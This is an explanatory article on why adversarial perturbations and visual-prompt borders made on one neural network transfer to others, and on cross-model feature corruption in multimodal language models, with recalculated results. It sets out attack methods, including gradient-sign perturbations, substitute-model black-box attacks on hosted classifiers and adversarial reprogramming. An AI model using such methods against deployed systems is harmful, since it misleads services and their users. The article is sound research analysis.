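# Why perturbations trained on one neural network degrade others: transferability and cross-model feature corruption

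## What happens when a perturbation made for one network is given to another?

A perturbation is a change to a neural network's input, such as a faint pattern laid over a photograph. Its designer usually finds it by optimisation, measuring how one network responds to changes in the pixels and adjusting the pattern until the network gives the desired response. This network is the source model, which many papers call the surrogate. A target model is any network that receives the finished perturbation but was not used in the optimisation. The perturbation *transfers* if it also has its intended effect on the target model.

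A perturbation can be designed to cause errors or to improve accuracy. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a network gets it wrong. A visual prompt is a learned pattern of pixels, often a border, added to every image to improve a network's accuracy on some task. Either kind of perturbation can disturb networks it wasn't designed for, and the disturbance need not resemble the intended effect. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave the name *cross-model feature corruption* to the large internal changes that a prompt trained on one model causes in others.

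### Features, loss and gradient

An image classifier takes an image x, a long list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, write the stack as a composition of functions, F(x) = fₙ(… f₂(f₁(x))), where each layer has its own weights. The stack can be split near the top into a feature extractor and a readout. The feature extractor, the lower and much larger part, turns the image into a vector φ(x) of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called features. The readout uses only these features to score each label, often with a single layer that computes a weighted sum.

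A perturbation can change a network's answer only by changing its features. Two networks may give the same answer for nearly every photograph and still compute different features, in vectors of different lengths. So a pattern that pushes the feature vector φ(x) in a useful direction in one network may not do so in the other.

The loss L(f(x), y) measures how wrong a network f is about an image x, and it is large when f assigns a low probability to the correct label y. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The same calculation also gives the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. To make a perturbation, designers hold the weights fixed and use the input gradient to change the image.

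### One optimisation with two signs

Call the perturbation d. The maker of an adversarial example solves

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over d, subject to |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

and the maker of a visual prompt solves

minimise the average of L(f(x + d), y) over all training images, subject to d = 0 outside a border.

Apart from the sign, the two problems differ in what they average over and in what limits d. An adversarial example is usually made for one image, though a universal perturbation adds the same d to every input. A *targeted* attack minimises L(f(x + d), y*) for a chosen wrong label y*. This makes it closer in form to a visual prompt than to an *untargeted* attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer. The similarity matters for transfer because a targeted attack and a visual prompt both need the target model to produce a specific output.

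The limits on d vary widely. A common choice for ε is 16/255, which means that no colour value may change by more than 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses this setting in its benchmark. Visual prompts have no such cap. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues, 2022) uses a border 30 pixels wide on an image of 224 by 224 and doesn't require it to be invisible. With C colour channels, height H, width W and border width p, the border has 2Cp(H + W − 2p) free values, which is 69,840 here, or 46% of the values in the image.

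The simplest way to attack the first problem dates from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Near x, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of d and the input gradient. If each pixel value may move by at most ε, the best choice is to move every one of them by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

d = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

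The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, and it works because tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn, while the largest change to any input stays at ε regardless of n. Random noise of ±ε per input shifts the output by zero on average, and typically by about εm√n in either direction if all the weights have magnitude m. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three values per pixel, √n is about 388, so the method's step shifts the output about 388 times as far as noise of the same size.

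The iterated version takes T smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))), with x₀ = x and α = ε/T.

The clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of its value in the original image. Wang and colleagues use ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Later variants add momentum to the steps or average over an ensemble of source models.

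### Three outcomes on a target model

The following figures are invented. They illustrate how a visual prompt and a targeted adversarial perturbation, both made on the source model, might affect three other networks. All numbers are percentages of images.

| Network | Correct, clean images | Correct, with prompt | Correct, under targeted attack | Given the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
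| Source model | 70 | 82 | 0 | 100 |
| Target A: intended effect transfers | 70 | 79 | 12 | 80 |
| Target B: effect lost, accuracy falls | 70 | 41 | 20 | 2 |
| Target C: little change | 70 | 69 | 68 | 0 |

Saying only that "the perturbation transfers" tends to hide what happened with target B, where a prompt meant to raise accuracy lowered it and an attack meant to produce one particular label produced miscellaneous errors. For an untargeted attack, the distinction between A and B disappears, because any fall in accuracy serves the attacker's aim. This is one reason the literature on adversarial examples, which is mostly about untargeted attacks, can make transfer look more general than it is.

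*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports all three outcomes. The experiments used five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 100 images that all five classified correctly. Untargeted perturbations made for one network, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 scale, cut the accuracy of the other networks to between 5% and 39%. Perturbations of only 1.2 to 1.6 still cut the accuracy of the network they were made for to 0%, but left the others at 84% to 100%.

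Targeted perturbations produced the chosen label on the source model every time, but on the other networks in only 0% to 4% of cases. Liu and colleagues also sent the targeted images made on VGG-16, one of the five networks, to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the images and labels close to the attacker's choice for only 2%. The team judged closeness by eye because Clarifai doesn't use ImageNet's labels, so the 2% figure is imprecise, but the gap between the two figures is far too wide for that to matter.

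### Measuring transfer

Papers measure transfer in several similar-sounding ways. Liu and colleagues report the target model's accuracy for untargeted attacks and the *matching rate*, the share of images that receive the attacker's label, for targeted ones. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes the *fooling rate* as the most popular measure. This is Q/P, where P is the number of examples that cause an error on the source model and Q is the number of those that also cause an error on the target. Wang and colleagues use the *attack success rate*, which divides by the total number of adversarial examples, whether or not they fooled the source model.

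The choice of denominator can matter a lot. In Wang's benchmark, the iterated attack, run on the convolutional network ResNet-50, succeeds on 99.6% of images on ResNet-50, 36.5% on VGG-16 and 7.5% on a vision transformer, a network of a quite different design. The one-step attack succeeds on only 49.2% of images on its source model, but on 54.6% on VGG-16 and 11.9% on the transformer, so success on the source model is evidently a poor guide to success on other models. Dividing by P would change little for the iterated attack but could change a lot for the one-step attack.

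These counts record only whether the label changed. Gu and colleagues list two finer measures. The first is the rank the target model gives to the true label (or the attacker's label) after the attack, which can reveal that a perturbation nearly worked. The second divides how far the source model's perturbation moves the target's output by how far a perturbation optimised directly on the target moves it. For a visual prompt, the natural measure is simply the signed change in the target's accuracy relative to unprompted images.

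These figures are hard to interpret without a control, because almost any change to an image lowers a network's accuracy if it is large enough. Random noise of equal size shows how much damage comes from size alone. Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise of the same root-mean-square size as their attacks, and their networks kept 67% to 86% accuracy. GoogLeNet had the lowest accuracy under noise, at 67%, but fell to 5% under perturbations made on VGG-16. Size could account for about a third of the errors in that pair, and the rest must come from the direction of the change.

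The earliest data on transfer also show why a baseline is needed. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took adversarial examples made for one simple linear classifier of handwritten digits and fed them to another, trained with a very strong penalty on large weights. The second classifier got 22.7% of them wrong, only 1.5 percentage points more than its 21.2% error on the undistorted digits. By the same reasoning, a visual prompt should be compared with a random border of the same area and contrast, since a vivid border over nearly half the image may well reduce a network's accuracy whatever its pattern.

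### Early history, 2013–2016

Szegedy and colleagues named adversarial examples and reported their transfer in the same paper. Their method looked for the smallest change to an image that would produce a chosen wrong label. They had expected the result to be an accident of one training run. To test this, they split the training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained three small networks. Perturbations made for the first network caused 100% error on it. They caused 26.2% error on a second network, which had different layer sizes but was trained on the same half of the data, and 5.9% on a third, which had the same layer sizes as the first but was trained on the other half. Noise of equal size caused 2.2% to 2.6% error, barely above the networks' ordinary error rate of about 2%.

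The 5.9% is a small excess and would be weak evidence on its own, but the follow-up was convincing. When the team kept the direction of each perturbation and increased its standard deviation from about 0.06 to 0.1 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1), the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of the new size still caused less than 3%. The original perturbations already had a direction that worked on the other networks, but the smallest perturbation that worked on the source model was too small to cross the other networks' boundaries between labels.

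Goodfellow and colleagues offered the first explanation, arguing that networks behave almost linearly near an image, so any direction with a positive dot product with the gradient raises the loss if followed far enough. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights and therefore share such directions. If they are right, different networks should also make the same mistakes. On digits that both a deep network and a plain linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. When a deliberately non-linear classifier replaced the linear one, agreement fell to 54.3%.

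*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how a network's output changes along a straight path away from an image, and found more non-linearity in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. This contradicts the linear account's assumption that the network is nearly linear around the image. The observation that networks share harmful directions still holds, but it now needs another explanation.

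Papernot and colleagues turned transfer into a practical attack on models whose weights the attacker cannot see. The attacker sends inputs to the hosted model, records only the labels it returns, and trains a substitute on these pairs. The attacker then shifts each input in the direction that changes the substitute's output fastest, asks the hosted model for new labels, retrains the substitute, and repeats the process. Finally, the attacker makes adversarial examples on the substitute and sends them to the hosted model. A digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online machine-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of these examples at an ε of 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. This perturbation is large, but people can still read the digits.

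Adversarial examples often transferred even when the substitute was much less accurate than the hosted model. One substitute began from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad and reached only 67% accuracy, against almost 95% for the hosted model, yet 78.72% of its adversarial examples transferred. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the result to quite different techniques, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. It also reports that 800 label queries were enough to craft adversarial inputs that models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified at rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

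Transfer matters for security because even when a model's weights are secret, an attacker can often use the gradient of a similar model instead. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes two kinds of attacker. One trains a substitute model on independently collected data and depends partly on luck, because perturbations do not always transfer. The other can query the hosted model and train a copy to mimic it, and can raise the transfer rate with more effort.

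The 2016 demonstrations had a favourable setting. Papernot and colleagues attacked models created through their own accounts, and they had uploaded the MetaMind training data themselves. They used none of that knowledge in the attack, but the tasks were small and well known. The Clarifai test by Liu and colleagues was harder because they knew neither the training data nor the label set, and they did not query the service to train a substitute. Most of their untargeted images still caused errors, but they could not control which error occurred when they used a single source model. This asymmetry between causing an error and choosing which one has remained a central fact about transfer.

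### From hostile frames to helpful ones

Visual prompts derive from an adversarial attack. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) tested whether a perturbation could make a network perform a different task. They placed a 36-by-36-pixel image containing one to ten white squares at the centre of a 299-by-299 frame of learned pixels, and assigned a different ImageNet label to each count, such as "white shark" for three. They then optimised the frame to minimise −log P(assigned label | framed image) plus a penalty on large frame parameters. Six ImageNet classifiers counted the squares with 97.6% to 99.99% accuracy. With other frames, the same classifiers identified handwritten digits with 95% to 97.5% accuracy and classified CIFAR-10 images, which are small photographs in ten classes, with 59% to 69% accuracy.

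Elsayed and colleagues point out that reprogramming, unlike the gradient-sign method, needs non-linear layers in which the frame and the image interact. In a linear model with weights v₁ for the small image x and v₂ for the frame θ, the output would be v₁·x + v₂·θ. The frame would contribute the same constant whatever the image showed, so it could push the model towards one answer but could not change how the model processes the image. One would expect the interactions in a non-linear network to depend on the details of its layers, and the team did train a separate frame for each of the six classifiers.

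Bahng and colleagues used the same procedure to improve accuracy. They froze all the weights and optimised one border per dataset to maximise the probability of the correct label. Most of their results concern CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its feature vector with those of short texts such as "This is a photo of a cat". Across twelve datasets, the border raised CLIP's average accuracy from 54.2% to 78.2%. A linear probe, a new readout trained on CLIP's frozen features, reached 83.1%.

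A visual prompt does not reliably give a large benefit even on its own source model. Accuracy rose from 5.1% to 88.4% on photographs of house numbers and from 40.0% to 96.4% on satellite images, but fell by about a point on pictures of food and of pets. On three vision models without a text component, prompting scored about 40 points lower than the linear probe.

The method appealed to Bahng and colleagues because a finished prompt can be used without access to the model that receives it. They imagine a pedestrian wearing a pattern that makes people easier for cars to detect. But someone has to optimise that pattern on a source model, and cars from different makers will run different models. To keep the pedestrian safe, the pattern must also help those target models, or at least not harm them.

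## Why can a visual prompt that helps one model harm another?

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Transferability of Visual Prompting for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested borders of this kind on six multimodal models (language models that also take images). In the main experiments, they trained a border on one model and gave it, unchanged, to the other five. Each of these borders raised the score of the model it was trained on. With the simplest training method, the effect on the other models ranged from a gain of almost 20 points to a loss of 14.

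### Six models and a 30-pixel border

Each of the six models has three parts in a row. A vision encoder f turns the image X into features, a projector h maps the features into the language model's input space, and the language model P writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a text t, the i-th token of the answer r has probability

P(rᵢ | h(f(X)), t, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁).

The border enters before any of this. Zhang and colleagues shrink an image of 224 by 224 pixels to 164 by 164 and fill the 30-pixel frame around it with learned values δ:

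T(X, δ) = Resize(X) + M ⊙ δ,

where M is 1 on the frame and 0 inside it. The picture keeps 54% of its original area. The training loss is the usual one for language models, with the border as the only thing that can change:

L_LLM(δ) = average over training examples of Σᵢ −log P(rᵢ | h(f(T(X, δ))), t, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁).

For CIFAR-10, the text t is "This is a photo of a" and the answer r is the name of the correct class. At test time, the model's answer is the class name, out of the ten, with the highest probability after that text. Only the source model's probabilities appear in the loss, so the optimisation uses no information about any other model.

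The source models were MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. The other four, BLIP-2, VPGTrans, BLIVA and VisualGLM, served only as targets. Seven of the ten datasets test image classification: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNette (a subset of ImageNet), SVHN (house numbers), and collections of pets, aircraft and food. In the other three, the model counts objects (CLEVR), judges whether a meme is hateful (Hateful Memes), or says whether a given object is in the picture (POPE). Scores are percentages of correct answers, except on Hateful Memes, where the score measures how well the model ranks hateful memes above harmless ones.

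Zhang and colleagues compared three ways to train the border. The plain prompt follows Bahng and colleagues. EVP, from *Unleashing the Power of Visual Prompting at the Pixel Level* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), refines the prompt with two techniques from work on transferable adversarial examples. It varies the input images during training and normalises the gradient so that its size doesn't affect the step length. Zhang and colleagues' own method, Transferable Visual Prompting (TVP), adds two terms to the loss.

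### What happened on CIFAR-10

These are the accuracies with borders trained on MiniGPT-4. The last row is a recalculation from the published scores.

| Model | No border | Plain prompt | EVP | TVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (source) | 87.35 | 92.40 | 97.97 | 98.33 |
| InstructBLIP | 88.11 | 82.07 | 84.57 | 92.82 |
| BLIP-2 | 82.41 | 78.58 | 83.39 | 91.69 |
| VPGTrans | 84.63 | 85.82 | 86.93 | 88.70 |
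| BLIVA | 89.23 | 78.85 | 86.45 | 87.48 |
| VisualGLM | 91.81 | 81.29 | 85.92 | 87.53 |
| Mean change, all six (published) | | −4.09 | +0.28 | +3.83 |
| Mean change, five unseen models | | −5.9 | −1.8 | +2.4 |

The plain prompt raised MiniGPT-4's accuracy by five points but lowered BLIVA's and VisualGLM's by more than ten points each. Accuracy fell for four of the five unseen models and rose by about one point for the fifth, VPGTrans.

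The published averages overstate transfer because they include the source model, MiniGPT-4. Under EVP, the unseen models lost points on average, but including MiniGPT-4's gain of 10.6 points turns that loss into a small published gain. TVP improves the unseen models' scores on average, though by less than the published figure, and BLIVA and VisualGLM still score lower with it than with no border.

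The same recalculation for all ten datasets gives these mean changes on the five unseen models, with the published six-model figure in brackets. All the borders come from MiniGPT-4.

| Dataset | Plain prompt | EVP | TVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −5.9 (−4.1) | −1.8 (+0.3) | +2.4 (+3.8) |
| CIFAR-100 | −3.2 (−2.4) | −1.0 (+0.7) | +3.2 (+4.9) |
| ImageNette | −0.1 (+0.5) | −2.4 (+0.8) | +3.4 (+5.8) |
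| SVHN | +6.5 (+9.9) | +13.9 (+17.5) | +22.4 (+24.7) |
| Pets | +3.1 (+4.5) | +2.8 (+6.7) | +6.4 (+10.2) |
| Aircraft | +0.5 (+4.0) | +1.1 (+4.9) | +1.2 (+5.2) |
| Food | −4.5 (−0.9) | −1.4 (+4.0) | +1.9 (+6.7) |
| CLEVR | −1.8 (+2.9) | +1.8 (+8.6) | +5.5 (+11.5) |
| Hateful Memes | −3.5 (−2.5) | −0.7 (+0.1) | +1.3 (+1.7) |
| POPE | −1.8 (−1.4) | −1.9 (+0.9) | +0.7 (+3.2) |

EVP's published average gain is positive on all ten datasets, but it becomes negative on six of them when the source model, MiniGPT-4, is excluded. TVP's average stays positive on all ten, so the main claim for the method still holds, although most of its published gain on aircraft comes from the source model.

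Averages also hide how often a prompt helps, harms or makes little difference on a target model. In 50 results for the plain prompt on unseen models (five models, ten datasets), the border helped in 12 cases, harmed in 19 and made little difference in 19, where help or harm means a change of more than two points.

### SVHN, where the plain prompt often helped

The plain prompt trained on MiniGPT-4 raised that model's score on photographs of house numbers from 38.8% to 65.6%. It also improved three of the five unseen models, though by less. BLIP-2 rose from 33.1% to 52.7%, VPGTrans from 31.6% to 43.0%, and InstructBLIP from 29.0% to 37.8%. VisualGLM hardly changed, and BLIVA fell from 33.3% to 27.0%.

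Part of the contrast with CIFAR-10 is arithmetic. A model that is right nine times in ten has a lot to lose from any disturbance, and a model close to guessing has little. Suppose a border scrambles the answer on a fraction q of images, so that the model in effect picks one of the ten labels at random. Accuracy then moves from a to

(1 − q)a + q/10.

BLIVA's drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 corresponds to q = 13%. On SVHN, where BLIVA starts at 33%, the same q would lower its accuracy by only three points. VisualGLM, which starts at 21% on SVHN, would lose 1.4 points. A border could therefore damage a model's processing equally on both datasets but look harmful on only one.

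This explains the smaller losses but not the gains. BLIP-2 gained 20 points on house numbers, which is too much to be chance, so some of what the border did for MiniGPT-4 must have helped BLIP-2 too. Low starting accuracy doesn't reliably predict a benefit either. On the food photographs, where the models start between 6% and 47%, the plain prompt lowered BLIP-2's accuracy by 13 points and VPGTrans's by seven.

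Transfer can also work in only one direction. The SVHN border trained on MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's score by nine points, while the one trained on InstructBLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's score by nine.

### The authors' diagnosis and their two remedies

Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to overfitting to the source model. In their account, training amplifies features that only the source model can use. On other models, the border still causes large feature changes, which disrupt what those models learned in pre-training. They call this cross-model feature corruption. Besides accuracy figures, they offer plots in which the CIFAR-10 classes blur together once the border is added, though such plots need careful reading.

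Their first remedy, Feature Consistency Alignment (FCA), penalises the distance between the source model's features with and without the border:

L_FCA(δ) = average of ½ ‖f(T(X, δ)) − f(X)‖².

The second, Task Semantics Enrichment (TSE), uses CLIP's image encoder g₁ and text encoder g₂. For each training image, Zhang and colleagues write a description t_X containing the right answer and compute

L_TSE(δ) = average of exp(τ · cos(g₁(T(X, δ)), g₂(t_X))),

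where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and τ is a constant. The value is high when CLIP finds that the bordered image matches its description. The full objective is

L(δ) = L_LLM(δ) + λ₁ L_FCA(δ) − λ₂ L_TSE(δ),

with a minus sign before the last term because the match should improve. Each training step moves δ by a fixed length against the gradient of L. Strictly speaking, TSE makes CLIP a second source model, since the border now has to work on CLIP too.

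To separate the two remedies, Zhang and colleagues trained borders on MiniGPT-4 with each of them alone. Their published averages again include MiniGPT-4. On the five unseen models the mean changes are:

| Added to EVP | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette | SVHN | CLEVR | Hateful Memes | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.8 | −2.4 | +13.9 | +1.8 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| FCA | +2.5 | +0.1 | +17.8 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
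| TSE | +0.2 | +0.4 | +21.1 | +3.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Both | +2.4 | +3.4 | +22.4 | +5.5 | +1.3 | +0.7 |

Each remedy improves on EVP on all six datasets. FCA accounts for all of the gain on CIFAR-10, while TSE accounts for most of it on SVHN. The SVHN result makes sense if the models there need help with the task more than they suffer from the border disrupting good features.

The best evidence for the diagnosis is that FCA barely changes the accuracy of MiniGPT-4, the source model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 goes from 97.97% to 97.95%, and it changes by no more than 1.6 points on any of the six datasets. So some of the feature change under EVP did not help MiniGPT-4, and removing it made the border work better for the other models.

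When transfer works, the gains can be large. A TVP border trained on InstructBLIP raised BLIP-2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 96.0% without any training of BLIP-2. Zhang and colleagues reached 99.1% by fine-tuning all of BLIP-2. Training a single border on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP together improved results further on most tasks.

### Border width, and how noisy the figures are

A wider border has more learned values but leaves less room for the picture. Zhang and colleagues varied the width for TVP on CIFAR-10. With MiniGPT-4 as the source, the mean change on the five unseen models was:

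| Width in pixels | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area left for the picture | 91% | 83% | 67% | 54% | 41% | 31% | 8% |
| Source model's accuracy | 94.3 | 96.0 | 96.8 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| Mean change, five unseen models | +2.0 | +2.1 | +2.9 | +2.4 | +1.6 | +0.4 | −5.0 |

Even a five-pixel border gives the unseen models most of the benefit. With an 80-pixel border they lose five points on average, although MiniGPT-4 still does almost seven points better than with no border, even though the picture fills only a twelfth of the area. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels across, so shrinking them to 64 pixels need not destroy any detail. But it does change the apparent size of the objects, and the border is tuned to make up for that on the source model.

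The individual scores behind these averages vary widely. With TVP borders trained on InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 scores 92.5% at width 10, 82.8% at 20, 96.0% at 30, 86.4% at 40 and 93.6% at 50. Width alone seems unlikely to cause these swings. More likely, two training runs that work equally well for the source model can differ by ten points on a given target. The published tables give one score per setting, with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or two between methods mean little.

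This also matters for the comparison with EVP. Zhang and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ for TVP from 15 combinations by validation accuracy, but didn't specify which model's accuracy they used. If the target models' accuracy counted, some of TVP's advantage would come from picking the luckiest of several noisy runs. The advantage is probably too consistent across datasets for this selection alone to explain it.

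### Does overfitting explain harm?

Overfitting explains why the border's benefit disappears on other models. If the border exploits details that only MiniGPT-4 has, the other models' accuracy should stay the same. Explaining a ten-point loss requires the further assumption that the border also interferes with the other models.

The training loss allows this harm. Let Δ = f(T(X, δ)) − f(X) be the change in an image's features. Some of Δ raises the source model's probability of the right answer. The rest may lie in directions that the source model's later layers ignore, and plain training does nothing to remove it. If a target model's later layers do respond to those directions, the change will disturb its predictions in a large and arbitrary way, which will mostly make them worse if they were mostly right before. FCA shrinks Δ as a whole, and the part it can remove with the least effect on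 the source model's accuracy is the part that model doesn't need, which fits the ablation. On this reading, the harm comes from feature changes that training left unconstrained, and "overfitting" only partly describes the problem.

Shrinking the image and adding a border may by themselves lower the models' scores by several points, whatever the border's pattern. Zhang and colleagues compare their results only with the full-size image without a border, and report no control with a blank or random border. The published losses therefore combine the effects of shrinking the image, adding any border, and using this particular border.

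Their experiment on the amount of training data gives a hint. With only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the plain prompt left MiniGPT-4 at 83.1%, four points below its accuracy with no border, so an inadequately trained border can hurt even the model it was meant for. The five unseen models lost 8.8 points on average. With all the training images, MiniGPT-4 rose to 92.4% and the average loss on the unseen models shrank to 5.9 points.

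The harm to other models did not grow as the prompt fit the source model better, which suggests that fitting the source too closely was not the cause. EVP supports this, since it fits MiniGPT-4 far better than the plain prompt does and harms the other models less. These results don't prove that the frame and the shrinking did the damage, because a badly trained border differs from a blank one, and more training images also make a border less dependent on particular pictures. But they do suggest that a good part of the plain prompt's harm on CIFAR-10 is common to all models, and that training on the source model reduces it a little for the others and a lot for the source.

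The loss from adding any border can't explain all of the harm, though. Borders of the same size from the two source models leave BLIVA at 27.0% and 51.0% on SVHN. Both borders take up the same area and shrink the image equally, so the difference must come from their patterns.

### The models share an encoder

Zhang and colleagues mention in their appendix that all six models share the structure of ViT-G/14, a large vision transformer. They argue that different projectors and training procedures still make the models diverse. However, four of the models share the same ViT-G/14 weights as well as the structure.

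The common ancestor is *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023), which uses a pretrained vision transformer, the ViT-g/14 of EVA-CLIP, and keeps it frozen. (Another version uses a smaller encoder from CLIP.) BLIP-2 trains a small network called the Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors, which gather information from the encoder's output and pass on 32 vectors of 768 numbers each. A final linear layer converts these into the language model's input format.

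The other three models build on BLIP-2. Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) built *InstructBLIP* by retraining only BLIP-2's Q-Former, which in their version also receives the user's instruction. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *MiniGPT-4* by freezing BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former and training a single linear layer between the Q-Former and a different language model. Hu, Xu and colleagues (2023) built *BLIVA* from InstructBLIP. They retrained the Q-Former and added a second path that carries the encoder's output for each image patch directly to the language model. They kept the encoder frozen because unfreezing it caused the model to lose previously learned knowledge. Zhang and colleagues appear to have used the published weights, judging by their installation instructions on the Ecosyste.ms page *Transferable Visual Prompting for Multimodal Large Language Models*.

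| Model | Vision encoder | Q-Former | Language model in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-g/14, frozen | started from the weights of BERT, a language model, and trained on images and captions | Flan-T5-XL |
| MiniGPT-4 | the same, frozen | BLIP-2's, frozen | Vicuna-7B, version 0 |
| InstructBLIP | the same, frozen | BLIP-2's, retrained | Vicuna-7B, version 1.1 |
| BLIVA | the same, frozen | InstructBLIP's, retrained | Vicuna-7B, version 0 |

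Apart from rounding and any differences in preprocessing, the encoders in these four models compute the same features from the same bordered image. The border changes MiniGPT-4's encoder features as much as BLIVA's, yet MiniGPT-4 gains five points on CIFAR-10 and BLIVA loses ten. Corruption at the encoder's output therefore can't explain the difference, which has to arise later, in how the Q-Former, the projector and the language model use those features.

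"Feature corruption" could still be the right description if it refers to the Q-Former's output. MiniGPT-4's architecture diagram counts the Q-Former as part of the vision encoder, and if f in Zhang and colleagues' formulas includes it, the features of MiniGPT-4 and BLIVA do differ. Either way, the corruption begins with an identical change in both models, and their later layers respond to it differently.

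Their results include an unplanned test of which later layers matter. BLIVA has the same version of Vicuna as MiniGPT-4, but its Q-Former descends from InstructBLIP's. With plain prompts, BLIVA does better with borders from InstructBLIP than with those from MiniGPT-4 on nine of the ten datasets, by 7.8 points on average. We would expect the opposite if the language model mattered most. InstructBLIP may produce better borders in general, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, because BLIP-2, VPGTrans and VisualGLM gain only 0.2 to 1.7 points on average from the same change of borders. This points to the Q-Former, although BLIVA and InstructBLIP also had similar instruction training.

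BLIVA's extra path probably does little harm, even though it gives the language model vectors for the border without the Q-Former's filtering. ViT-g/14 cuts the image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, and with a 30-pixel border, 112 of them contain only border. But over the ten datasets, plain prompts from MiniGPT-4 lowered the scores of BLIVA and InstructBLIP, which has no such path, by the same 2.3 points on average.

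Zhang and colleagues instead emphasize the language model when they discuss VisualGLM, the model that TVP helps least. They note that VisualGLM uses GLM, whereas the others use relatives of LLaMA. But according to their appendix, BLIP-2 uses Flan-T5-XL, which comes from a different family, and on CIFAR-10 BLIP-2 gains more from TVP than any other unseen model, whichever source the border comes from. Something else about VisualGLM is more likely to explain why TVP helps it least.

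The shared encoder also limits how far the success of TVP generalises. FCA measures feature change only on the source model. If the target has the same encoder, limiting the change in the source also limits it in the target. This is not guaranteed when the target's encoder was trained separately, and none of the models in the experiments is known to have such an encoder. TVP may work on those models too, but the published results mostly concern models that share an encoder.

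### Prompts found by search instead of by gradient

If pixel-level optimisation caused the harm, human-readable prompts should transfer well. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (Kim, Shimose and colleagues, 2026) offers a small test of this with commercial models. Its visual prompts combine written instructions with short programs that edit the image, for instance by drawing lines or cropping. A language model proposes an idea in words, turns it into code, tries it on 30 images and analyses the failures to guide the next idea. The search needs neither gradients nor access to the target model's weights.

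Kim and colleagues ran the search separately for three models on the task of counting how often two lines cross, then tested each model with the best prompts found for the others. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 66.3 | 8.2 |
| Found with Gemini: show solved examples | 90.5 | 82.9 | 59.1 |
| Found with Claude: count in three overlapping pieces | 87.9 | 87.8 | 31.0 |
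| Found with GPT-4o: crop to the important regions | 62.3 | 35.0 | 57.1 |

Their conclusion that such prompts are "rarely transferable" is stronger than these numbers support. Four of the six transfers between models helped the receiving model. The prompt found with Gemini improved all three models, and GPT-4o did slightly better with it than with its own prompt. Still, the best prompt for one model may not be the best for another, and a prompt that helps one model can seriously harm another. The cropping prompt multiplied GPT-4o's accuracy by seven and nearly halved Claude's.

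The prompts contain no invisible pixel patterns, so those can't explain the harm. GPT-4o started at 8.2% accuracy, well below what guessing should achieve when the answer is usually 0, 1 or 2, so it was making some systematic error that cropping evidently interrupted. Claude had no such error to correct, so cropping just left it with an incomplete image. One task and one prompt per model are too little evidence for general claims, but they do show that a prompt can fit one model's weakness and harm a model without it, even when people can read every step of the prompt.

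## What do plots of mixed-up features show?

Zhang and colleagues support their diagnosis of feature corruption with scatter plots. They plotted the visual features of CIFAR-10 images in InstructBLIP and BLIVA, with and without a plain border trained on MiniGPT-4. Each dot is one image. The classes form separate groups on clean images but mix together when the border is added. In the caption, they attribute the loss of accuracy to this mixing.

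But InstructBLIP still classified 82% of the bordered images correctly and BLIVA 79%, where guessing would give 10%. The language model receives the picture only through the visual features, so those features must still have distinguished the classes well enough to produce these scores. How much we can infer about the features from a mixed plot depends on how the plotting method works.

### How t-SNE places the points

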